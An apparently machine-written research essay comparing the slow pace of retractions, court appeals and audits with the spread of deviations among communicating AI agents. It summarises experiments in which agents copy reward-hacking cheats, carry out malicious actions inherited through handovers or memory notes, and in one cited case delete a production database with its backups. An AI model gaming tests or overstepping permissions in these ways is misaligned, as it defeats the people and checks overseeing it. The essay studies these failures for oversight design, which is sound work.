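# Slow institutional error correction and fast-spreading deviations among AI agents

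## The problem stated as an argument

Courts, scientific journals and public bodies have procedures for finding and undoing their mistakes. Journals retract papers, higher courts hear appeals, and auditors audit agencies' accounts. These procedures usually take months and often years. People trust them largely because of features that seem to need time: someone gathers evidence, hears those affected and gives reasons, and the person who decides had no part in the original mistake.

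AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, and organisations have begun to run many of them side by side. Agents that can read one another's messages and files can also copy one another's misbehaviour, perhaps within hours or less. Some researchers want to give these groups of agents their own institutions, modelled partly on human ones. But a procedure designed for human errors may take effect long after an error has spread among agents, and speeding it up may remove what made it reliable.

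### Agents, their links and value deviations

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop. A large language model (a system trained on text that generates text in reply) receives a goal and plans a step. Surrounding software turns the plan into an action, such as running a program or sending an e-mail. The model then receives the result and plans again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares ordinary language models to copilots and agents to autopilots.

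Agents can reach one another through anything that one can write and another can read, such as a message in ordinary language, a structured request between programs, or a shared folder. Memory is a slower channel, in which an agent leaves notes after a task and a later agent starts by reading them. A design flaw can look like contagion through these channels, because organisations often run many copies of the same agent, and if the design has a flaw, every copy has it from the start. Cutting the links between agents would stop contagion but would not fix the shared flaw.

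A value deviation is a lasting change in what an agent pursues or permits itself to do, away from what its developers and users intended. (Words such as "pursues" describe patterns of behaviour here and do not imply human-like intent, a caution Reid and colleagues also give.) A false belief is different because correct information is enough to fix it. For example, an agent that deletes a folder it mistakes for a scratch copy only needs to be told what the folder is. If the agent knows this and has a rule against deletion, but still deletes this folder and the next one, the problem is something other than a false belief.

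It is harder to tell a deviation from a single copied act. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tried to do so by giving agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code written merely to satisfy the test. Most agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, but this could have been only copying. Vaid then set a second problem with no teammates' work to look at. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

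Something carried over from one task to the next, but almost entirely in the running conversation. The models' weights, the numbers set by training, never changed. How long such an effect lasts therefore depends on how long the conversation runs and what the agent writes into memory. In Vaid's larger networks of 256 agents, where no submission was labeled "accepted", cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. They seem to have copied the cheating without any value deviation.

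### What a retraction, an appeal and an audit do

A retraction withdraws a published paper's standing as a reliable source, usually leaving the text in place under a notice. The journal's editor or publisher decides whether to retract, though authors can request it, and a reader or university can report a concern and press for an answer. An appeal asks a higher body to re-examine a decision. The losing party normally has to start it, often before a deadline. An audit compares records and conduct with a standard, whether or not anyone has complained. A board, regulator or legislature orders it, or the law requires it at fixed intervals. An outsider who suspects wrongdoing can usually only ask for one.

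Who may start the procedure matters a good deal for agents. When an agent copies a cheat that passes the check, no agent in the group has lost anything, so none has grounds for an appeal. The people harmed are outside the group and may not know. An agent could still report the problem, much as a reader writes to a journal. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while other models mostly used the cheat. Of these procedures, only an audit can find errors that nobody reports.

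Containment stops an error from spreading further, without deciding who was right or repairing the damage. Correction establishes that something was wrong, undoes it where possible and updates what people or agents have built on it. When a journal attaches an "expression of concern" to a paper during an inquiry, it warns readers before reaching a finding, which is a weak form of containment. If a retraction follows, it begins the correction, but later papers that relied on the result still need attention.

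An institution can correct an error without stopping its spread, or the reverse. In one of Vaid's experiments, a line added to the shared record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat. The verdict was prompt and clear, but the cheat remained readable, and the share of agents copying it fell from 96% to 68%. Cutting the agents off from the record would have stopped the copying but left the faulty test in place.

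### The argument in five steps

1. Institutional correction takes months to years.
2. Deviations among communicating agents spread in hours or less.
3. Correction that lags far behind a spread fails.
4. The slowness comes from deliberation and independence, so speed costs reliability.
5. Therefore these institutions are poor models for self-correcting agent populations, unless their designers change them.

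The claims about speed in steps 1 and 2 are empirical, but the measurements are uneven. Journals and courts date their decisions, so anyone can check how long they take. Most experiments on agents, including Vaid's, count rounds instead of hours, and not all of them find that deviations spread. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a randomised test, reports that a cheating peer raised the rate of cheating but that no clear contagion appeared among the agents under study, few of which posted anything for the others to read.

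Step 3 compares the correction delay with the doubling time, and neither means much alone. The correction delay is the time from the start of an error until a correction takes effect. The doubling time is how long the number of affected agents takes to double early in a spread. If that number doubles every hour, one affected agent becomes about a thousand during a ten-hour delay, provided the population is large enough. If it doubles every month, the same delay hardly matters. The word "fails" is also ambiguous. A retraction that comes after everyone has read the paper has failed to prevent the spread, but it may still repair the record.

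The argument depends mostly on step 4, the claim that speeding up institutions does damage. Without it, the argument shows only that today's institutions are too slow for agents, and the solution would be to speed them up. But a correction delay includes both working time, when someone examines the case, and waiting time, when the case lies idle. If a case takes a year and sits in a queue for eleven months of it, an institution could decide it much sooner without deliberating less. Independent review need not take long either, since several reviewers can work at once without seeing one another's findings.

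Agents might also do the correcting. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that agents that produce claims quickly can also replicate and re-examine them continuously. He proposes a record that treats publication as a provisional judgment and links each correction to the later work that relied on the contested finding. This would weaken step 4 considerably if the agents' errors were statistically independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake did not make another's more likely. But Törnberg also notes that agents that share an underlying model may share its errors, so agreement among many of them may be weak evidence. Review would then be faster but less independent, and the trade-off in step 4 would concern the choice of reviewers rather than the time review takes.

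The conclusion in step 5 is milder than it first sounds, because "unless" leaves room for redesign. But redesign can also create problems. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), a study of rules for groups of agents, points out that institutions add computation and new ways to fail, and examines which failure each rule can repair. The same question is useful for slow correction, because a rule that shortens the queue of cases awaiting a verdict does nothing if agents ignore the verdict.

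### Who makes the argument, and which speeds they cite

No single source sets out all five steps. Reid and colleagues come close to steps 2 and 3 when they write that a failure can cascade through a system of agents "faster than a human can intervene", and that oversight built around human-paced escalation becomes saturated. They don't give a measured speed. They think narrow permissions, separation of duties and audit trails carry over from humans to agents with some extension, but they would change the reliance on people stepping in case by case.

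Kolt, a legal scholar, reaches a similar conclusion from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. That law relies on incentives, monitoring (including financial audits) and enforcement after the fact. He argues that all three might fail for agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which work at "unprecedented speed and scale". He thinks monitoring might fail largely because following such agents closely would use up the benefit of delegating to them. He calls using other AI agents as monitors promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors can have the same faults.

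*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) states the mismatch most explicitly but offers the weakest evidence for it. The paper describes a "temporal mismatch" between agents that act at machine speed and governance that works at human speed. It cites two figures from computer security, 27 seconds and 22 seconds, and concludes that a process in which a person must notice, evaluate, escalate and act cannot intervene in time.

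The 27-second figure comes from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*. It is the fastest "breakout" time the security company observed in 2025, meaning the time a criminal intruder took to move from the first system to another. The average was 29 minutes. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi call the 27-second case AI-enabled. CrowdStrike reports a sharp rise in attacks by groups that use AI, but in its announcement it does not link this case to AI or to agents that communicate.

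The 22-second figure is the median time between one criminal group's break-in and the hand-off of access to a second group, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant. In 2022 the hand-off took more than eight hours. The time fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred tools during the break-in. Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

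Neither figure measures how fast one agent picks up a deviation from another, so neither can support step 2. They do show that a human defender can face events too fast for any meeting or memo, which lends some support to step 3 by analogy. The hand-off figure is slight evidence against step 4, because doing the preparatory work beforehand removed nearly all of an eight-hour delay.

As a remedy, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose software that permits, alters or blocks an agent's action in under a tenth of a second. They present it as a design that nobody has yet tested in use. In the terms above, it is mostly containment. In ambiguous cases the software pauses for a human reviewer, so those decisions still happen at human speed.

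Other writers reach step 5 while relying less on the difference in speed, or not at all. Törnberg opens with an incident of July 2026 in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, found a way to communicate and began to coordinate. He treats human institutions, above all science, as a starting point, but says researchers must test the rules of those institutions on agents before trusting the rules. He has a stake in this because he designed and runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research agents. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on bring home the catch. They argue that agents lack the norms, reputations and laws that give people a reason for restraint. Their example doesn't depend on how fast the boats are. If Bariach and Law are right,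 quicker correction alone will not be enough, because agents would also need some reason to heed it.

### Three problems that resemble this one

Law often lags behind technology. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) show in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act, first proposed in April 2021 and in force since August 2024, took shape before agents were in wide use. Lawmakers have since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators can close this gap between technology and law by passing better rules. The correction problem would remain even under an up-to-date statute, because a court or regulator would still need time to decide each case. The two problems overlap in one respect, because Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight leaves regulators without the tools to intervene in what agents do.

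A deviation can spread faster than a reviewer can correct it, even if the reviewer has only one case, when that case takes three weeks and other agents keep copying the deviation in the meantime. This is a different problem from having too many actions to approve. Reid and colleagues describe oversight as dependent on a reviewer who can keep up with the pace and number of an agent's decisions, and more agents mean more decisions. A thousand agents would overwhelm that reviewer just as much if they never communicated, and extra staff or fewer approval requests would help with that volume.

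Finally, a single agent can do great damage quickly even if its deviation doesn't spread to other agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents, describes a coding agent that deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with every volume-level backup, in roughly nine seconds. The agent's access token gave it far broader permissions than its routine task required. No appeal or audit, however fast, could have helped within nine seconds. Narrower permissions would have helped, as would a required pause for human approval before the deletion.

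## How long retractions, appeals and audits take

Measurements largely support the argument's first step, that institutional correction takes months to years. But a correction has several stages, and most published figures cover only a few of them. Someone detects the error and files a complaint or an appeal, an investigator gathers evidence, the accused party replies, someone decides, and the institution publishes the decision. In the last stage, uptake, the people who relied on the error learn of the decision and change what they do.

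Most of the work is in the middle stages, when people gather evidence, prepare a reply and reach a decision. Detection and uptake are mostly waiting time, because nobody is examining the case. Filing and publication need little work but can still take a long time, for instance when a complaint sits unread. During the reply stage, the accused works on a defence while the institution waits.

### From publication to retraction

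*Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) covers all 2,047 English-language papers that PubMed, an index of biomedical research, listed as retracted in May 2012. The mean time from print publication to the retraction notice was 32.9 months. Delays ranged from under a month to 25 years, and the very long ones raise the mean. Steen and colleagues estimate that journals retract about half of the papers that need it within 20 months.

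Papers with fabricated or falsified data took 46.8 months on average to be retracted, and papers with scientific errors took 26.0. Steen and colleagues suggest that misconduct may take longer to prove. They also point out that discovering one fraud sends investigators back through the author's earlier work. In 2011 journals retracted 69 papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt and his associates, on average 80 months after publication. Some of that time probably passed before anyone doubted the papers, so it doesn't reflect slow procedure.

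Figures like these leave out papers that journals have not yet retracted, which can make retraction of recent papers look faster than it is. In a search made in May 2012, a paper from 2010 could show a delay of at most about two years, however slowly journals worked. When Steen and colleagues sorted papers by publication date, the time to retraction seemed to halve, from 49.8 months for papers published up to 2002 to 23.8 months for later ones. When they sorted the same papers by retraction date, it rose slightly, from 29.6 to 33.8 months.

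They also estimated how many retractions were still to come. In the past, about 68% of eventual retractions came within three years. Journals had already retracted 151 papers from 2010, so the final total should be about 151 / 0.684, or 221. This estimate holds only if future retractions follow the old pattern, and it excludes flawed papers that nobody catches.

More recent studies of single fields report median times to retraction of one to a little over two years. Vettori and Iudici (2026), in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, searched the database of Retraction Watch, an organisation that tracks retractions, and checked the results by hand. The median for 381 papers on rheumatic disease was 18 months, and 31% took more than three years. The median changed little across the decades, from 21 months in 2000–2009 to 16 in 2010–2019 and 17 in 2020–2023. Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations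 of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, studied 887 papers about microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes and may serve as signs of disease. The median was 22 months for the 789 papers with a known retraction date. Papers on brain and spinal tumours took about 26 months to be retracted, according to *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*.

Wadhwa, Rasendran and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Trends, Characteristics, and Citations of Retracted Articles in Cardiovascular Medicine*, found some evidence that cardiology journals have become faster at retracting papers, though the trend only just reached statistical significance. They used a five-year follow-up period so that newer papers would not seem to be retracted faster only because they were recent. Journals retracted 42% of the 445 papers within a year and 77% within five.

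Some retractions are quick partly because the authors ask for them. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* reports a median time to retraction of only one year across 884 retractions in clinical research, 40% of them started by authors. When an author admits a mistake, most of the need to gather evidence and wait for a reply disappears.

### From complaint to decision

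These studies cover only retracted papers, so they can't show how many complaints go unanswered. In *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025) tracked their own complaints instead. From November 2017 to April 2024, they wrote to editors and publishers about 891 papers whose data they thought untrustworthy, explained their concerns in detail, and followed up when nothing happened.

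By the end, 263 of the papers had a decision. The estimated median time to a decision was 38 months, treating each open case's wait so far as a minimum. Only 13% had one within a year. Shivantha and colleagues made the complaints, so they are not neutral about the merits. But 227 of the 263 decisions were retractions or expressions of concern, though the undecided complaints may be weaker.

The differences between publishers suggest that much of this is waiting time. Karger decided seven of its nine cases, with a median of seven months. Elsevier decided 61 of 204, with a median of 42 months, and Termedia decided none of 11. One journal on contraception finished most of its cases, usually by retraction, while another decided none of its 11. Shivantha and colleagues remark that authors are unlikely to send all their bad papers to one journal and their good ones to another. If the cases are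 about equally hard, the extra months come from how journals handle them. But Karger's figure rests on nine papers, and nobody has logged the hours editors spent.

Procedure also adds delay. Many journals follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which set no time limits and recommend that the authors' own institution investigate, so the journal waits on a body with a conflict of interest. *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry* reports that formal investigations by the US Office of Research Integrity, which deals with misconduct in federally funded health research, averaged 20 months between 2001 and 2010, and that some lasted at least nine years. It also recounts the case of the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, whose fraud was publicly confirmed in 2012, with a recommendation to retract 183 trials, 12 years after other researchers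 raised concerns about his data.

In 2023, a British House of Commons committee recommended that publishers assess a concern and respond within two months. Publishers handled few of the 891 complaints in close to that time.

### Citations after retraction

A retraction corrects little if people who use the paper never hear of it. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) collected passages from open-access articles that cite retracted biomedical papers. They counted only citations from after the calendar year of the retraction, to allow for articles already in press. Of 13,252 such passages, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

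Zhu and colleagues found much the same in microRNA research. Other articles cited the retracted papers 6,327 times after retraction, and only 19 of a sample of 478 citations noted the retraction. Most of the citing articles mentioned the paper as background, which may do little harm, but 14 used it in their methods and one used the retracted data in a new analysis. Retraction may have slowed citation slightly, because retracted papers were less likely than comparable ones to be cited more often afterwards than before. Journals later retracted 12 of 414 articles that cited these papers, against 36 of 7,954 comparison articles. That doesn't prove that the bad data caused the later retractions, because businesses that sell fake papers may have produced both the original papers and the articles citing them.

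A scientist who downloaded a paper before its retraction has a copy with no retraction notice, whereas Vaid's agents at least had the reversed verdict in the same record as the cheat.

### Two Lancet papers

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield and twelve co-authors published a paper in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported that Wakefield had received undisclosed money from lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers, and ten of the co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation. The journal did not retract the whole paper until February 2010, days after Britain's medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. The retraction came twelve years after publication and six years after Deer's newspaper report. The regulator's hearing took up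 two and a half of those six years.

The second paper appeared in the same journal on 22 May 2020. It reported that Covid-19 patients who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine died more often. The data came from hospital records that Surgisphere, a small company, claimed to hold for about 96,000 patients. Three days later the World Health Organization announced that it was pausing its own trial of the drug. In the following days more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter questioning the data, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication.

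This retraction was fast partly because outsiders could check some of the numbers at once. Surgisphere's data, for example, showed more Covid-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded at the time, so detection took days. The reply stage was also short, because three of the four authors did not defend the paper. They arranged an independent review, and when Surgisphere refused to hand over the full data, they asked for a retraction. Prominence alone is a poor explanation for the speed, since both papers were famous and appeared in the same journal. Steen and colleagues also found that a journal's standing explains only about 1% of the variation in time to retraction for fraud.

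That refusal also made the decision simpler. *The Lancet* did not have to establish whether anyone had invented the records, only that the authors could no longer vouch for them. In Wakefield's case, the regulator was examining a doctor's conduct. His career was at stake, and he contested the charges. An institution can decide much faster when the author has to show that a claim is sound than when someone has to prove misconduct. But it also learns less, and the 2020 retraction did not establish what had happened inside Surgisphere.

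The retraction took only 13 days, but the World Health Organization had already paused and resumed its trial by then. Despite the publicity, only 95 of 200 later citations to the two retracted Surgisphere papers (the other had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*) acknowledged the retraction, according to earlier counts that Hsiao and Schneider collect. For Wakefield's paper, the share rose from 38% in 2005–2010 to 72% in 2011–2018. These shares are high compared with the usual 5% or so.

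Other Covid-19 retractions also look quick. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* gives a median time to retraction of 45.5 days for journal papers and 10.5 days for preprints (papers posted without peer review). But these times could be calculated for only 26 papers, and the disease was too new for any paper about it to have taken several years to retract.

### Appeals

The US federal courts of appeals publish times for separate stages, so their figures come closest to separating work from waiting. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* gives medians for the year to September 2025. The two sides take 6.0 months from the start of the appeal to file their main written arguments (briefs). The case then waits 4.4 months until judges hear it or take it up on the papers alone. The ruling comes 3.2 months after a hearing, or 0.3 months (about nine days) after judges take up a case without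 one. The median for a whole appeal is 9.9 months, less than the sum of the stages because each stage covers a different group of cases.

Cases spend most of the 4.4 months waiting in a queue, although judges and their clerks do some of their reading then. The briefing period also includes some idle time. The federal rules normally give the appealing party 40 days to write its brief once the trial record is on file, and the other side 30 days to answer, for a total of 70 days. The remaining months go to assembling the record and to extensions, some of which the lawyers need.

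The median varied by regional court, from 4.6 months in the Eighth Circuit, based in the Midwest, to 15.3 months in the Second, which includes New York. Newer figures for the year to June 2026, from U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*, are 5.8 and 15.9 months. Part of the gap reflects time spent on hearings rather than inefficiency. The Second Circuit held a hearing in about half of the cases it decided on the merits in the year to September 2025, and the Eighth in about a sixth.

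The same courts handle narrower requests faster, taking a median of 1.7 months over original proceedings, such as requests to order a lower court to act, and miscellaneous applications (U.S. Courts, *Table B-4D*). Fully argued appeals are slow elsewhere too. The Court of Justice of the EU (2026) reports that its appeals took 15.1 months on average in 2025, down from 18.4 the year before.

### Fraud before anyone finds it

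Most of an audit's delay comes before the auditor arrives. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is a survey in which members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners described 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers. The typical fraud ran for 12 months before detection, compared with 24 months for false financial statements and 18 months for frauds discovered by outside auditors. These times exclude the investigation and repair that follow. The survey also omits frauds that nobody has found, just as the studies of journals omit unretracted papers.

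Outside auditors checked the accounts of 83% of the organisations in the survey but were the first to uncover at most 3% of the frauds. Tips led to the discovery of 43%, and more than half of the tips came from employees. An audit can find an error that nobody reports, but in practice it usually doesn't. ACFE notes that audits of this kind also have purposes other than catching fraud.

Constant checking seems to shorten the time it takes to detect fraud. Automated transaction monitoring caught frauds after a median of seven months, and surveillance after six. Organisations that held surprise audits detected fraud in eight months, compared with 16 for the others. Those organisations may be more careful in other ways, so the audits may not explain the whole difference. Still, an annual audit plausibly leaves a thief undisturbed for most of the year.

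### Accident investigations publish twice

Aviation accident investigators are expected to report facts before they finish their work. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the investigating state should send out a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident, giving the facts so far and leaving the cause open. It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue an interim statement on each anniversary.

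On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The US aviation regulator grounded similar aircraft the next day, and airlines could check their own aircraft without waiting for the full investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates but does not regulate, published a preliminary report a month later saying that four bolts that should have held the panel appeared to be missing. The Board determined the probable cause in June 2025, more than 17 months after the accident. Investigators spent much of that time reconstructing how the bolts came to be missing and examining Boeing's factory and the regulator's oversight.

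Step 1 therefore holds for final decisions but less so for what comes before them. An institution can state facts within a month even when it needs a year or more to explain them.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Legislators have begun to set time limits for AI, but they apply to the filing stage. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The first report may be incomplete, and the authority receiving it must take appropriate measures within seven days. These limits will have little effect before December 2027 because lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which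 a voluntary EU code of practice specifies as 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

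All of these periods begin when the company discovers the incident or concludes that one has happened, so they don't limit how long detection takes. In the fraud figures, the median time to detection was a year. Apart from the EU's seven days, the periods also put few limits on how soon anyone must act on a report. A company could meet every deadline while other agents kept copying the deviation.

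| Procedure | What the figure covers | Time | Work or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical retractions (Steen and colleagues) | Publication to retraction | Mean 32.9 months | Not separated |
| Rheumatology retractions (Vettori and Iudici) | Publication to retraction | Median 18 months | Not separated |
| MicroRNA retractions (Zhu and colleagues) | Publication to retraction | Median 22 months | Not separated |
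| Complaints to journals (Shivantha and colleagues) | Complaint to decision | Median 38 months | Probably mostly waiting |
| Wakefield's paper | Publication to full retraction | 12 years | Six years before public exposure, six after |
| Surgisphere paper in *The Lancet* | Publication to retraction | 13 days | Mostly work |
| US federal appeals (U.S. Courts) | Start of appeal to ruling | Median 9.9 months | About 4.4 months in a queue |
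| EU appeals (Court of Justice of the EU) | Whole appeal | Mean 15.1 months | Not separated |
| Workplace fraud (ACFE) | Start of fraud to detection | Median 12 months (18 if an outside auditor found it) | Almost all waiting |
| Aviation accidents (Annex 13) | Accident to report | 30 days preliminary, 12 months final (targets) | Largely work |
| AI incidents (EU, California, New York) | Awareness to first report | 24 hours to 15 days (legal limits) | Filing only |

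## How fast deviations spread among agents

Step 2 of the argument is the claim that deviations among communicating agents spread in hours or less. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from controlled experiments.

A deviation spreads when one agent starts it, other agents come across it in a message, a shared record or a file, and some of them adopt it and expose more agents. To last, it must also outlive the conversation in which an agent picked it up, usually because an agent wrote it into memory or a file. The spread can fail at any of these stages. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, for example, few agents posted anything, so most saw little that they could adopt.

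### Starting without an example

Agents sometimes cheat when they have nobody to copy. In Vaid's experiments with faulty tests, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who worked without it. Every team member had read the same sentence, so several could start cheating at once without any contact.

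Deviations can be far rarer than this and still turn up in a large population. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from a security lab at the Chinese company Tencent, gives a formula for this. If an agent starts a deviation with probability p at each opportunity, the chance of at least one start in M independent opportunities is 1 − (1 − p)^M. When p is one in 10,000, the chance over 10,000 opportunities is 63%. Copies of one model working on similar tasks don't fail independently, so real failures may come in clusters.

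### Accepted and rejected examples

When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. That comparison could mislead, because a problem that tempts one agent probably tempts its teammates too. Vaid avoided this difficulty by giving agents planted records with zero, one, two or three accepted cheats. One cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model behind four-fifths of the 20,111 agents (counting an agent once for each round it worked). GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without an accepted cheat in the record and 86% of the time with one. GPT-5.6 Terra was less easily swayed, but its rate still went up from 17% to 58%. Two more cheats in the record added at most ten percentage points.

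Agents copied a cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected, but most still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, almost always with a rejection beside it, 59 cheated.

Agents probably copy a teammate's cheat for two reasons. An "accepted" mark may work as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The record also shows them how to cheat. Every honest solution fails the faulty test, so the teammate's cheat is the only code they can see that passes. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the code. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

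These are the most extensive experiments on the question, and Vaid fixed their designs and predictions in advance. However, they appear in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Vaid holds equity in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations. All the tasks are programming problems with one broken test, and most begin with a cheat that the experimenter planted.

### Taking over another agent's unsafe work

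Wu and colleagues tested a situation closer to a handover between coworkers. They wrote 20 simulated office and technical tasks, such as responding to a security incident or releasing software, each with a clearly prohibited action. An agent received a legitimate request in the normal version and a malicious one in the direct version. In the handover version, it received a record of unfinished work by another agent, which had accepted the malicious request and was about to carry it out. The new agent's only instruction was to continue. They used a protected log to count the prohibited actions that the new agent itself carried out.

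Across four model set-ups, agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of handovers. This gap combines the effect of the handover with that of a malicious request, which appears in the inherited record but not in the normal task. When agents received the malicious request directly, they obeyed it in 10–90% of cases, and the handover raised that rate by 5 to 45 percentage points. The smallest increase was in a model that already obeyed 90% of the direct requests, so it had little room to get worse.

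The researchers ran each scenario only once per condition, so zero harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 14%. They generated the unsafe records with a model that had been modified to refuse less, and natural failures may look different. They also stopped after one handover, so the results don't show whether the second agent would have influenced a third.

The harm looks more like completing a prepared step than adopting a goal. When Wu and colleagues cut the inherited record short, one model, GLM-5.3 Flash, did harm in 6 of the 22 cases that still included a fully prepared action and in none of the 38 that broke off during reasoning or ordinary text. If the agent's goals had changed lastingly, the harm should have depended less on whether the record included a prepared action.

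The same study tested whether agents in supposedly separate evaluation runs could reach one another. With the default settings of one public testing tool, two containers (sealed environments for running software) could exchange data over a shared network. The researchers made that connection themselves. The test therefore shows that a path existed, and the handover experiment shows that agents are susceptible, but neither shows agents finding the path and spreading anything along it.

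### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to measure how cheating spreads. Each agent worked on one programming problem over five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, 64 planted agents were honest, and no submission carried an "accepted" mark. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. At that rate, the number of cheating agents doubles about every two rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

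Contagion can't explain all of this. The 11% is about 21 of the 191 agents that were free to choose in each network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. At least 15 of the first 21 must therefore have started cheating for some other reason. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. Some of the growth may therefore come from agents reacting in the same way to the same discouraging evidence.

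The problem itself mattered even more. With the same kind of planted cheater, cheating grew on one problem and never began on the other. Each agent had only one problem and the counts match four networks over four rounds, so the 3,055 agents that all followed the rule on the second problem appear to have worked in separate networks. If so, their conduct doesn't show that a copied cheat fades when the task changes.

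Task difficulty also affected how cheating spread along chains of agents. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models until they cheated on coding tests, then showed their code to fresh agents. Each later agent saw only the code of the agent before it, so only the first fresh agent saw the original cheating code. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating along the chain. On tasks that the models usually failed when they didn't cheat, the cheating persisted in several chains. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one kind of cheat became more common from link to link, and the justifications written into the code became more frequent and more persuasive.

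A message can also keep spreading after its original content has faded. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to produce messages that led agents to adopt a cause and pass it on. The researchers sent these messages through chains of up to ten agents, wiping each agent's conversation between meetings so that only its files survived. In many chains, the agents kept passing something on, but the cause faded. For example, a message about American dominance became, several agents later, a note about the software the agents ran on. To detect such changes, the researchers asked agents questions that would reveal the original belief. Some of the messages preserved it, partly because they included an instruction to copy the text word for word.

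### Goals that stay in memory

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent can leave a harmful goal for a later agent to carry out. The first agent's prompt gave it such a goal. The agent lacked the permission or opportunity to act on the goal, but it could write notes to memory. A second agent, with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, then read those notes in a session where the action was possible. The 20 scenarios included deleting a company's only copy of its manuals and reporting an innocent customer for fraud.

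When the prompt stated the goal outright, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs, with rates ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt described only what the first agent cared about, the rate was 18%. Without a misaligned prompt, the second agent never pursued the goal.

To see how long a goal lasts, the researchers put up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents, in ten combinations of model and scenario. In eight of these, the memory grew considerably, and five of those eight still produced the harmful action at close to the highest possible rate after 100 sessions. The sessions in between could add notes but not delete any, so the original note was certain to survive, and the experiment measured only whether later agents would still act on it.

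The goal died out only in the three most harmful combinations. In one, the eleventh session added a note calling the earlier entry a hostile attempt and warning others not to follow it. In another, the first session checked the instruction against its surroundings and flagged it as inconsistent. In the third, no session rejected the goal, but its effect weakened as about 59 kilobytes of other notes piled up. In the first two, agents corrected the error without human help, but the harm in both was fairly plain.

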